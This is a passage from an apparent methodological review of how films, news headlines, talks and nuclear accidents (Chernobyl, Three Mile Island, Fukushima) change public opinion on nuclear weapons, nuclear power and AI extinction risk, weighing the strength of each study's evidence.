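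The researchers first estimated each September respondent's probability of having seen the film. They used demographic traits, political views, trust in institutions and other opinions that the film was unlikely to alter, and so avoided the mistake of matching on worry. They then used the probabilities in two ways. One was matching. The other was inverse probability weighting, which leaves people unpaired but counts some more heavily than others. If p is the probability of having seen the film, the usual weights are

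viewers: 1/p; non-viewers: 1/(1 − p)

A viewer whose type had only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the film counts as ten people, while a viewer with an even chance counts as two. Few older or less-educated people saw the film, so those who did get more weight, which makes the weighted groups of viewers and non-viewers more alike.

Viewers were more supportive of arms control negotiations under both methods, by roughly a quarter to half a point (4 to 8 per cent) on the seven-point scale. The difference remained when they were compared with people who still planned to see the film, the group most like them. The film had no reliable effect on the other three outcomes. Viewers tended to be less supportive of withdrawing the American weapons, the opposite of what disarmament campaigners had wanted, but this difference was not consistently significant.

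The third method was difference-in-differences. It normally requires knowing what viewers thought beforehand, but the April sample contained different people, none of whom could yet have seen the film. The researchers therefore used the September data to predict which April respondents would go on to see it, and calculated

(actual viewers in September − predicted viewers in April) − (actual non-viewers in September − predicted non-viewers in April)

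Translation errors in the April questionnaire made the questions on using nuclear weapons unusable, but each of the other three outcomes had at least one usable item. In April, predicted viewers and predicted non-viewers supported arms control negotiations about equally, but in September, actual viewers supported them more than non-viewers did.

This evidence is weaker than if the same people had answered both surveys. Suppose that people with a long-standing interest in diplomacy were more likely to see the film and had always supported arms control more. If the model did not account for that interest, the predicted viewers in April would show about the same support as everyone else, while the actual viewers in September would show more. The calculation would then show a rise even though nobody had changed their mind. The method removes only the fixed differences that the model could predict.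 The researchers also ran versions with predicted viewers in both surveys, which avoids comparing predicted viewers with actual ones but measures less directly what happened to people who watched the film.

Their results depended on such choices. Of the 90 difference-in-differences estimates for arms control, 51 were statistically significant. None of the 180 estimates for this outcome showed a significant fall in support. The consistent direction is encouraging, but every estimate used the same respondents, so the significant results don't independently confirm each other.

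A further check compared non-viewers who planned to see the film with those who did not. If only watching the film mattered and the adjustments had worked, the two groups should have held the same views. About 35 per cent of the estimates for arms control, and 30 per cent of those for adding nuclear weapons, showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The researchers thought indirect exposure was a particularly plausible reason, because people who planned to see *Oppenheimer* may have read and talked about it more. In that case, comparing viewers with them understates the film's total effect. Alternatively, the groups may always have differed in ways the model did not account for, which would make the apparent effect on viewers suspect too. Average attitudes across the whole sample were fairly stable from April to September, which is evidence against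 a large effect of the publicity.

A small unmeasured difference between viewers and non-viewers could account for the finding. In the weighted analyses, an unmeasured trait would make the result statistically insignificant if it explained between 2.2 and 5.9 per cent of the remaining variation in both viewing and support for arms control. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.24 with each. Interest in international politics could plausibly be correlated that strongly with both.

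A small effect on support for negotiations is nevertheless plausible, because the film shows the bomb's dangers without arguing that countries should give it up. About a fifth of the September sample had seen *Oppenheimer*, so a rise of 0.25 to 0.5 points among viewers would raise the national average by only 0.05 to 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

### Regular viewers and fans

Television series offer another way to reduce selective exposure. In 2018 the American political drama *Madam Secretary* ended its season with an episode in which the United States almost launches a nuclear attack on Russia by mistake. Kim (2020), in *Nightwatch*, surveyed 295 regular viewers of the series before and after that episode. Regular viewers who missed it make a fairly good comparison group, because missing one episode of a favourite programme is probably more accidental than choosing not to see a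 film.

Kim found that the episode increased knowledge of nuclear issues only among viewers who were more liberal, less inclined to favour military force and more opposed to nuclear weapons. More conservative and hawkish viewers felt more positive emotion in response to the storyline but learned less. An average over the whole audience can therefore hide a change in part of it, and such a story may mainly teach people who already agree with it.

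The evidence on pandemic films is much weaker. In *Pandemic practice*, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 310 Americans in April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Seventy-two had never seen a pandemic film, 143 had seen one or two, 73 had seen several and 22 had seen many. Those who had never seen one felt less prepared for the pandemic than those who had seen several, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and personality. The researchers proposed that frightening fiction lets people rehearse for real disasters.

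Scrivner and colleagues asked respondents to rate their own preparedness, and people who like to think about disasters may both watch films about them and feel ready for them. Fans of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films also reported being better prepared. Alien-invasion films teach nothing about viruses, so either watching them is a very general kind of rehearsal or the result reflects the kind of person who enjoys them. The researchers warn that their study is correlational.

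Some people may also have watched pandemic films because of the pandemic. In *Contagion Went Viral*, Chambers (2023) describes how Google searches for *Contagion* rose in January 2020 and again in March, when lockdowns began in the West and more people watched the film. Someone who saw it in March because they were already following the outbreak closely would have been counted in April as having experience of pandemic films.

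### Chernobyl and The AI Doc

There appears to be no controlled study of the audience for HBO's 2019 drama series *Chernobyl*, although commentators soon argued about its influence. An opinion article in Physics World objected that the series showed the hazards of nuclear energy but none of its advantages, and warned that it could increase public fear. The historian Wellerstein (2019), who put the audience at more than eight million, asked friends and colleagues what had interested them in the series. They had known almost nothing about the accident beforehand. This suggests that viewers had something to learn, but Wellerstein called the inquiry "entirely non-systematic", and it did not measure whether anyone became more afraid.

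In a poll that summer by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 30 per cent of 1,608 respondents thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, down from 69 per cent in 2000 (The Moscow Times, *Russians’ Fear of Chernobyl Repeat Hits Record Low, Poll Says*, 2019). A Levada sociologist said fear had declined because the generation that remembered the accident was disappearing. The poll did not compare viewers with non-viewers, and the two figures are 19 years apart, so the series could have raised fear among its audience without reversing the long decline.

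The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher asks experts about the promise and dangers of AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, announced its release on Netflix in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) and hoped that the film would create "massive public pressure". There appears to be no controlled study of its audience either.

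The closest evidence on AI comes from a talk at Harvard University the same month about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same questionnaire before and after the talk and a two-sided discussion. Their median estimate of the probability that AI, if developed unimpeded, would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject well changed less.

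That is a large shift in perceived risk, but the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and half of them already put the probability at 50 per cent or more. They answered the second questionnaire just after hearing the arguments, and there was no comparison group of people who did not attend.

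## Randomised experiments with warnings and film clips

Random assignment deals with selective exposure more thoroughly than matching does because it tends to balance even traits that no survey recorded. The estimated effect is the average answer among people who saw a film clip or warning minus the average among people who did not.

The setting of these experiments is artificial. The average effect includes people who would normally have ignored the message, and participants usually answer within minutes, before they can forget it or hear anyone dispute it. Online experiments also leave out indirect exposure and public replies such as George Shultz's after *The Day After*. They can show that a message can change people's answers, but a real media event might change them by more or by less.

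### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

Some critics complain that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all from the online panel Prolific. Nobody took part twice.

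Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be if they occurred.

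The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column adjusts for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered, because with that many, chance alone could easily have produced three or four "significant" results.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
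| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The warnings raised concern about catastrophe modestly, by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. The capability question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Some participants may have come to think a catastrophe more probable, and others only that it was possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions on likelihood and impact.

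Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction hypothesis. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The other estimates for immediate harms are all positive. Reading about extinction may have made AI seem more powerful in general. But the control group read no news about AI, so any such news might have had the same effect.

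In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated both kinds of harm about equal in impact. Many participants must have already seen warnings about extinction by 2024, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of the first ones they saw.

The experiments also measured distraction only in individuals. Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff, so these institutions could neglect present harms even if their readers or voters did not. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

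### The trailer for A House of Dynamite

Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, which began streaming on Netflix on 24 October 2025, portrays the 18 minutes before a single nuclear missile hits the United States. Shortly before it opened, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, paid for a test of its two-minute trailer. One thousand Americans watched the trailer and another thousand watched something unrelated.

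Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, gives these results for the people who saw the trailer:

- 44.9 per cent said nuclear weapons keep us safe;
- 75.6 per cent wanted a world without nuclear weapons;
- 74.3 per cent thought the United States should work to reduce nuclear weapons globally;
- 68.8 per cent said that reducing nuclear risks was important to them personally.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, writes that viewers were less likely than the control group to give the first answer and more likely to give the other three. But no published account appears to include the control group's percentages, so readers can't calculate how large the differences were. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

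NTI had an interest in a positive result. In its guide to the film, *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE*, it urges readers to get friends and family to watch it, contact the White House and donate to NTI. NTI also had experience with controlled tests. Harmony Labs' *Nuclear Narrative Report* (2022) describes earlier randomised trials for the organisation, with neutral control content and 10,000 survey responses in all. The trailer test was well designed, so publishing the missing percentages would make it useful evidence.

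Kimball predicts that people who see the whole film "will surely feel even more strongly". That is plausible, but the test used only the trailer. The whole film also reached the public alongside criticism. The Pentagon reportedly complained that it exaggerated how often American missile defences fail, and participants who watched the trailer answered before that dispute began.

### An audience that chose to come

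The Harvard book talk in March 2026 was closer to a real public debate than five headlines on a screen. The audience heard a 13-minute case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then about 35 minutes of discussion in which the moderator raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the floor. But everyone had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

The rise in the median estimate of the risk, from 50 to 70 per cent, exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average rise was 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, and 3 points among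 the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The setting is a bigger worry than outside news, because little else can have happened in an hour to change people's minds about AI. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both questionnaires, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second. The speaker, Nate Soares, and the moderator, Greg Kestin, also wrote the report on the survey.

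The survey included the text of the 2023 extinction statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed with it, and afterwards 96 per cent did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent, which suggests that the talk mainly strengthened a view the audience already held. A randomised experiment would have shown how much of the change was due to the talk, by giving seats to a random half of the people who wanted to come and surveying the rest at home.

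### What remains after days or weeks

An effect that disappears within a week matters much less than one that lasts until an election. The best measurements of how quickly effects fade come from studies of other kinds of message. In early 2006, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers randomise when its advertisements started in 18 media markets and how often they appeared on television. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked opinion with short telephone interviews that did not mention the advertisements, so respondents had little reason to give the answer a researcher might want.

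*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that television advertisements raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks they ran. The effect had disappeared by the following week, when it was −0.17 points.

The effects of other messages have lasted longer. Albertson and Lawrence (2009), in *After the Credits Roll*, analysed two field experiments in which interviewers asked a random half of respondents to watch a programme at home. One programme was a five-part documentary series on drug addiction that the American public broadcaster PBS showed over three evenings in March 1998. It argued for treating addicts instead of imprisoning them.

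Not everyone obeyed. Of the 510 people in the group asked to watch, 244 saw at least part of the series, and so did 74 of the 579 in the control group. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have brought selective exposure back. Albertson and Lawrence instead compared everyone asked with everyone not asked, and scaled up the difference:

effect of watching = (average if asked − average if not asked) ÷ (share who watched if asked − share who watched if not asked)

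The denominator is 0.48 − 0.13 = 0.35, because the request led about 35 more people in every 100 to watch. The estimated effect of watching was 0.89 points on a 0-to-8 scale of support for treatment, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 points between the two randomly chosen groups. This estimate applies only to people who would watch only if asked.

Interviewers collected these answers 10 to 28 days after the series, so the change had lasted, but nobody measured opinion straight after the broadcast, so we don't know how much it had faded. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when Albertson and Lawrence counted only people who had watched the whole series.

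The second programme was a half-hour Fox News debate on affirmative action, broadcast the night before California voted on the issue in 1996. In interviews over the following weeks, Albertson and Lawrence found no effect on support for the proposal, turnout or how important people thought the issue was. The speakers argued for both sides, and many voters had probably made up their minds already.

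Neither programme raised how important viewers considered its subject, which is surprising given the studies of *The Day After*. Albertson and Lawrence thought any increase might have faded before the interviews. In the addiction study, ratings also had little room to rise, because respondents had already rated alcoholism between "important" and "very important" on average.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion articles or none. The articles moved policy attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects lasted at least a month.

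| Message | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements on television | +4.73 points while they ran | −0.17 points the next week |
| Newspaper opinion articles | About 0.5 on a seven-point scale | Persisted for at least a month |
| Documentary series on addiction | Not measured | +0.89 on a scale from 0 to 8 after 10–28 days |
| Television debate on affirmative action | Not measured | None found |

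A likely reason for the contrast is that the articles and documentaries gave people arguments for a policy, whereas Perry's main advertisement showed scenery and appealed to pride in Texas. Four messages are too few to establish this, and choosing a candidate differs from judging a policy. But a film trailer is more like an advertisement than an opinion article, so any effect of the *A House of Dynamite* trailer could well have faded within days. News headlines about extinction fall somewhere between an advertisement and an opinion article.

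### Concern without mobilisation

Some campaigners who take the extinction risk seriously think warning the public about it is a poor strategy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They expect messages such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch attention but then be "actively dismissed by most members of the public". They think warnings about jobs and children would mobilise people better.

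Their own evidence comes from 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to rank last even if every message would move people to act. The study had no message-free control group, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The result is reasonable evidence that Americans find extinction less compelling than jobs, but not that extinction warnings have no effect.

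The experiments contradict the idea that most people dismiss such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi found that concern rose after five headlines. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) is by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who published under a first name only. It reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the frightening one increased support for a six-month pause in development the most.

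Readers of the frightening and the hopeful articles were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the subject. Johanna advises caution because the study tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind. Still, the warnings changed people's policy views and intentions as well as their fear, at least for a few minutes.

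A much larger experiment on job losses found that people's intentions were a poor guide to their actions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement warning that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 per cent. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign a petition on the subject, but about 3 per cent signed when given a link to a real one.

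So about 14 people promised to sign for every one who did, and the subject was jobs, the theme that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Battiston and colleagues concluded that, overall, the political statements had shifted policy preferences but made people less willing to mobilise. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, too, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A wide gap between concern and action therefore occurs with warnings about jobs as well as warnings about extinction.

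*The Day After* also fits their argument poorly. They count it as a success in mobilising the public, which they explain by saying that many people in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and so could relate to nuclear war. But researchers found neither a change in policy preferences nor a new antinuclear movement.

A fair test would randomly assign people to warnings about extinction, warnings about present harms or no warning, and then record what they did. Hoes and Gilardi came close to this design, and their outcomes included support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether participants signed a petition. They report neither result in the main text of their article, but they have made the data public.

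## Surveys before and after nuclear accidents

Outside the Soviet Union, almost everyone learned of the Chernobyl explosion from the news. By chance, it happened between waves of several surveys about nuclear power. Because the accident was unexpected, publicity could not have influenced the answers people gave before it. Researchers rarely had such answers for the film *The Day After*, which was advertised before it aired.

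In other respects an accident is harder to study than a film. It provides evidence about how safe reactors are, so people who became more worried may simply have learned that the risk was higher than they thought. Chernobyl also exposed nearly 400 million people to fallout, according to *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988). European governments advised people to wash vegetables or keep children out of the rain, and some banned the sale of milk. A change in opinion could have come from the coverage, the contamination or the official response, and every country in Europe had at least one of these.

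### Four rounds of interviews in the Netherlands

The survey with the best timing was Dutch. For *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), the psychologist Bas Verplanken questioned the same citizens two months before the accident and three times after it:

| Time of survey | Attitude to nuclear energy | Judged probability of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant |
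|---|---|---|
| Two months before | Starting point | Starting point |
| One month after | More unfavourable | Far higher |
| Six months after | Partly recovered | Still rising |
| Nineteen months after | More unfavourable than ever | Higher again |

Between the second and third surveys, people became less hostile to nuclear energy, although they thought a catastrophe at home more likely than before. Over time, however, attitudes correlated more and more strongly with the judged probability of a catastrophe. Views of the benefits were the same a month after the accident as before it, but people later thought the benefits less likely.

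According to accounts of decay such as Downs's issue-attention cycle, concern should rise sharply and then gradually decline. The results from the first six months fit this pattern, but the fourth survey showed that the decline had been temporary.

The accident may not have caused the later rise in opposition. Thirteen months separated the last two surveys, there was no unaffected comparison group, and the Netherlands had its own dispute about where to build reactors. Answering the same questions four times may also have made people think harder about the subject. Other Dutch polls suggest that opposition stayed high, but they don't show it continuing to grow. *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* (Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet, 1995) reports that support fell after Chernobyl and recovered only slightly, and that about 60 per cent of the population held a negative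 view from 1986 to 1993.

Verplanken also asked people how much their attitudes had changed. Their answers were only weakly related to the change between their earlier and later responses. This is a reason to be cautious about any poll that asks people after an accident what they used to think, as the largest international poll on Fukushima did.

A second Dutch panel study questioned 286 people five times between December 1986 and October 1988. The average attitude was fairly stable, but individuals' attitudes were considerably less so. National averages can hide such changes when they offset each other. For example, if 40 supporters of nuclear power became opponents and 40 opponents became supporters, more than a quarter of the panel would have changed sides, but the overall percentages would be the same. Some of the change recorded in individuals' attitudes was probably just inconsistency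 in how people answered.

Supporters changed their minds more than opponents did, and were more likely to see both risks and benefits. People with such ambivalent views changed their minds more, whichever side they were on. Support for nuclear power may therefore be less stable than its level in the polls suggests. But the panel began eight months after Chernobyl, so it cannot show whether the accident made people's opinions less stable or they were already unstable.

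### More dread, less expected harm

Two small American studies found that an accident can make people more preoccupied with a danger without making them expect more harm from it. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, had given a questionnaire about ten hazards to 22 mid-career graduate students in Pittsburgh in early April 1986. In late May, 19 other students on the same programme completed it, along with 36 adults from a day-care centre, a consulting firm and a middle-class neighbourhood. These are the average ratings of nuclear power on scales from 1 to 7:

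| Rating | Students in April | Students in May | Everyone in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread, as a gut reaction | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Severity, or how certain a mishap is to kill | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |

Dread rose while perceived severity fell, although earlier research had treated the two as nearly the same. McDaniels sensibly explains this by noting that few deaths had been confirmed by late May, perhaps fewer than people had imagined a reactor disaster would cause.

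These changes are too small to rely on. The increase in dread among the students just missed statistical significance. The fall in severity was 0.68 points with a standard error of about 0.58, so chance could easily have produced it. The questionnaire also covered hazards such as cars and power tools, which Chernobyl should not have affected. Comparing the change for nuclear power with any change for those hazards would have shown whether the May students were simply more anxious people, but the article gives results only for nuclear power.

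For *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions of nuclear plant accident risks*, Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry questioned the same 69 residents of southwestern Washington State about a nearby nuclear plant five months before Chernobyl and one month after it. The residents thought and talked about the plant more often after Chernobyl, but their expectations of cancer and genetic damage from an accident there fell.

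Like the studies of *The Day After*, this one found a rise in salience without a rise in perceived risk. The fall in expected harm is less certain, because people may have answered those questions almost at random the second time. Their earlier and later answers were significantly correlated on only 10 of the 18 measures, and the two expectations that fell seem to have been among the other eight.

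Eiser, Hannover and colleagues (1990), in *Nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, examined whether people's opinions of nuclear power reflected how they usually made decisions. In the month after the accident, they gave a questionnaire to 840 people at universities in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands. People's usual way of making decisions had little to do with whether they favoured nuclear power. The survey could not measure change because it had no answers from before the accident, but it gives little support to the idea that opponents were simply people who made decisions in a panic.

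Existing opinions probably mattered more. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on Chernobyl and reports that responses across Europe varied with people's attitudes to nuclear waste. People who already doubted that the industry could dispose of its waste could easily see the disaster as confirming their doubts about the industry.

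### Fallout, news and official advice

Opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl in every Western country for which Hohenemser and Renn found polls. The size of the rise varied greatly, as did the radiation dose that the average person could expect over the next 50 years:

| Country | Rise in opposition just after the accident | Estimated dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 36 points | 3.5 |
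| Finland | About 30 points | 0.83 |
| Greece | About 30 points | 0.48 |
| France | 12 points | 0.22 |
| United States | 6 points | 0.004 |

Hohenemser and Renn found a correlation of 0.82 between radiation dose and the rise in opposition across the countries they compared. A year later, opposition had fallen from its peak in every country and just under half of the original increase remained, but the correlation was still 0.79. They concluded that the public had judged the danger fairly accurately, contrary to complaints that people had panicked.

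That conclusion is reasonable for countries as a whole, but the correlation cannot separate the effects of fallout from those of coverage. People cannot see or feel low levels of radiation, so they learned about the fallout from official warnings and from the news, which analysts thought had mostly reported radiation levels accurately. Governments in countries with more fallout also did more to protect people's food, which gave journalists more to report and families a daily reminder. Opposition may have risen because of the dose, the warnings or both. Hohenemser and Renn acknowledged that they could not say whether opposition or government action came first, since opposition might have pushed governments to act.

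A correlation between countries also does not show that the most exposed individuals reacted most. *Public responses to Chernobyl*, a review Renn wrote about a year after the accident, describes a detailed survey of West Germans. Early analysis suggested that people in heavily contaminated areas took no more precautions with their diet than people elsewhere. In this case, information affected behaviour more than radiation did. Some residents of clean areas were extremely worried, while local warnings in some contaminated areas were inadequate.

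The German survey also differs sharply from the studies of *The Day After*, which found that the film frightened people without changing their policy preferences. More than 70 per cent of the German respondents wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze its development, although only 15 per cent were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health. Another 46 per cent rejected that idea, and 39 per cent were unsure.

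Renn suggests that people were angry about confusing official advice and directed their anger at nuclear power. Shops in Switzerland and France did sell milk that German authorities would have banned, and German states disagreed about the limit. But a simpler explanation is that people were thinking about the next accident. A quarter of Germans thought that a reactor like the one at Chernobyl was no more dangerous than the average German reactor. Someone who believed that could reasonably oppose German reactors without expecting to fall ill from Soviet fallout.

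Distrust of governments does not explain the differences between countries very well either. In France, 63 per cent of people thought the government was not telling the truth, yet opposition rose by only 12 points. In West Germany, about 60 per cent at least partly trusted the federal government and other official bodies, yet opposition rose from 46 per cent in 1982 to 69 per cent shortly after the accident. The four-year gap makes the German figures a poor measure of Chernobyl's effect, but they are no evidence that trust protected the industry.

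Almost a third of the 1,965 Germans surveyed believed both the official sources and their antinuclear critics, apparently because they thought each side was emphasising different facts. Forty-three per cent called the television and radio coverage balanced, while 14 per cent called it too negative and 12 per cent too positive. These answers do not measure how much the coverage changed people's views.

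British polls have a better baseline because one was taken in March 1986, a month before the Chernobyl accident. In that poll, 53 per cent of people wanted either to build no more nuclear stations or to close existing ones. In May the figure was 75 per cent. The 22-point rise is far larger than the sampling error of ordinary polls, and few other events could have caused so large a change in two months. Britain's average radiation dose was slightly higher than France's, so a large shift in opinion did not require heavy fallout.

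### Three Mile Island and the undecided

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left no fallout in Europe, so any change in European opinion had to come from news and conversation. Renn reports that opposition rose only briefly in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia. Within a year, confidence in nuclear power there was back to its previous level or higher. It was higher in West Germany, which Renn attributes to the Iranian crisis of 1979 and its threat to oil supplies. People in Spain and Italy, however, became more sceptical and stayed so.

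Spain and Italy had also had many people with no firm opinion. Renn proposes an "inoculation effect", meaning that people who have already committed themselves to a view are better able to resist bad news about it. Hohenemser and Renn describe three reactions to an accident:

- Undecided people turn against nuclear power and stay opposed.
- Supporters waver, and some return to their old view if the accident does not affect them personally.
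- Opponents become more certain.

If this is right, opposition should rise most where many people are undecided, and fall back most where nearly everyone has taken a side. Greece and Yugoslavia fit the first prediction. Up to 30 per cent of people there had answered "don't know" before Chernobyl, and opposition rose steeply after it. Finland fits less well, because opposition rose about as much as in Greece even though fewer than about 5 per cent of Finns had been undecided. Finland had received more fallout than Greece, so the two explanations may apply to different countries.

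Part of the pattern also depends on how many people were undecided before the accident. If 30 per cent were undecided, opposition can rise by 30 points without any supporter changing sides. A poll that reports only the share opposed does not show whether the new opponents were previously undecided or supported nuclear power.

In the United States, opposition to a nuclear plant in one's own neighbourhood rose from 45 per cent in 1976 to 60 per cent in 1979 and 70 per cent in May 1986. Bauer and colleagues cite research showing that American support for nuclear power had been falling since the mid-1970s and that Three Mile Island reinforced this trend. Some of the increase between 1976 and 1979 would therefore have happened without the accident.

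### Swiss opinion before and after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Europeans were again far from the accident, and this time almost no fallout reached them. Researchers were better prepared than in 1986, especially in Switzerland.

Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 Swiss people five months before the Fukushima accident and again directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, as did trust in the industry and its regulators, and people saw more risks and fewer benefits. But the same considerations shaped opinion as before. People who saw large benefits were still more favourable than others, and those who had the most trust before the accident tended to have the most afterwards.

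Siegrist and Visschers (2013) followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland through a third survey in October 2011, reported in a separate article, *Acceptance of nuclear power*. Acceptance fell moderately on average, and individuals' answers in the three surveys were highly correlated. Most people became somewhat less favourable but kept roughly the same position relative to the others. The 463 appear to be the members of the larger group who answered every questionnaire. If so, the two articles are not independent evidence, and about two-fifths of the group had dropped out by October.

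*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) studies Swiss supporters of nuclear power who became opponents or undecided. It draws on telephone interviews with a panel about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. The long interval makes the survey a good test of whether changes in attitude last but a poor test of what caused them, because by the second interview the Swiss had been arguing about the future of their reactors for well over a year.

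Worry also rose. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) cites an annual survey of about 700 Swiss people that measures worry about radioactive contamination on a scale from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011. This increase was only 7 per cent of the length of the scale.

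Kristiansen and colleagues then ran three surveys of their own to see whether opinion recovered. They asked new samples to rate their opinion of nuclear energy from 1 (in favour) to 4 (against). The average was 2.9 in March 2012, 2.9 in March 2013 and 2.8 in early summer 2014. The drop in 2014 was statistically significant but tiny, and worry about an accident at a Swiss plant did not change significantly between 2012 and 2014.

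Coverage recovered more quickly. Two leading Swiss newspapers moved from a neutral to a negative tone after the accident, but less than a year later they covered the benefits of nuclear energy about as much as before, while still paying close attention to its drawbacks. If opinion had simply followed the tone of the news, it should have become clearly more favourable by 2013, but it did not. However, there is no comparable survey from before the accident, so opinion might have fallen and recovered before the first of the three surveys.

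### Interviews on both sides of 11 March

The Fukushima accident also happened while surveys were already under way. The International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to samples in many countries, was asking about the environment in 2010 and 2011. Vogl's *Fukushima Effect on Environmental Attitudes* used interviews from 32 countries to compare answers given before and after the accident. The perceived danger of nuclear power stations rose from 67 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. General environmental concern was almost unchanged, at 49 before and 48 after.

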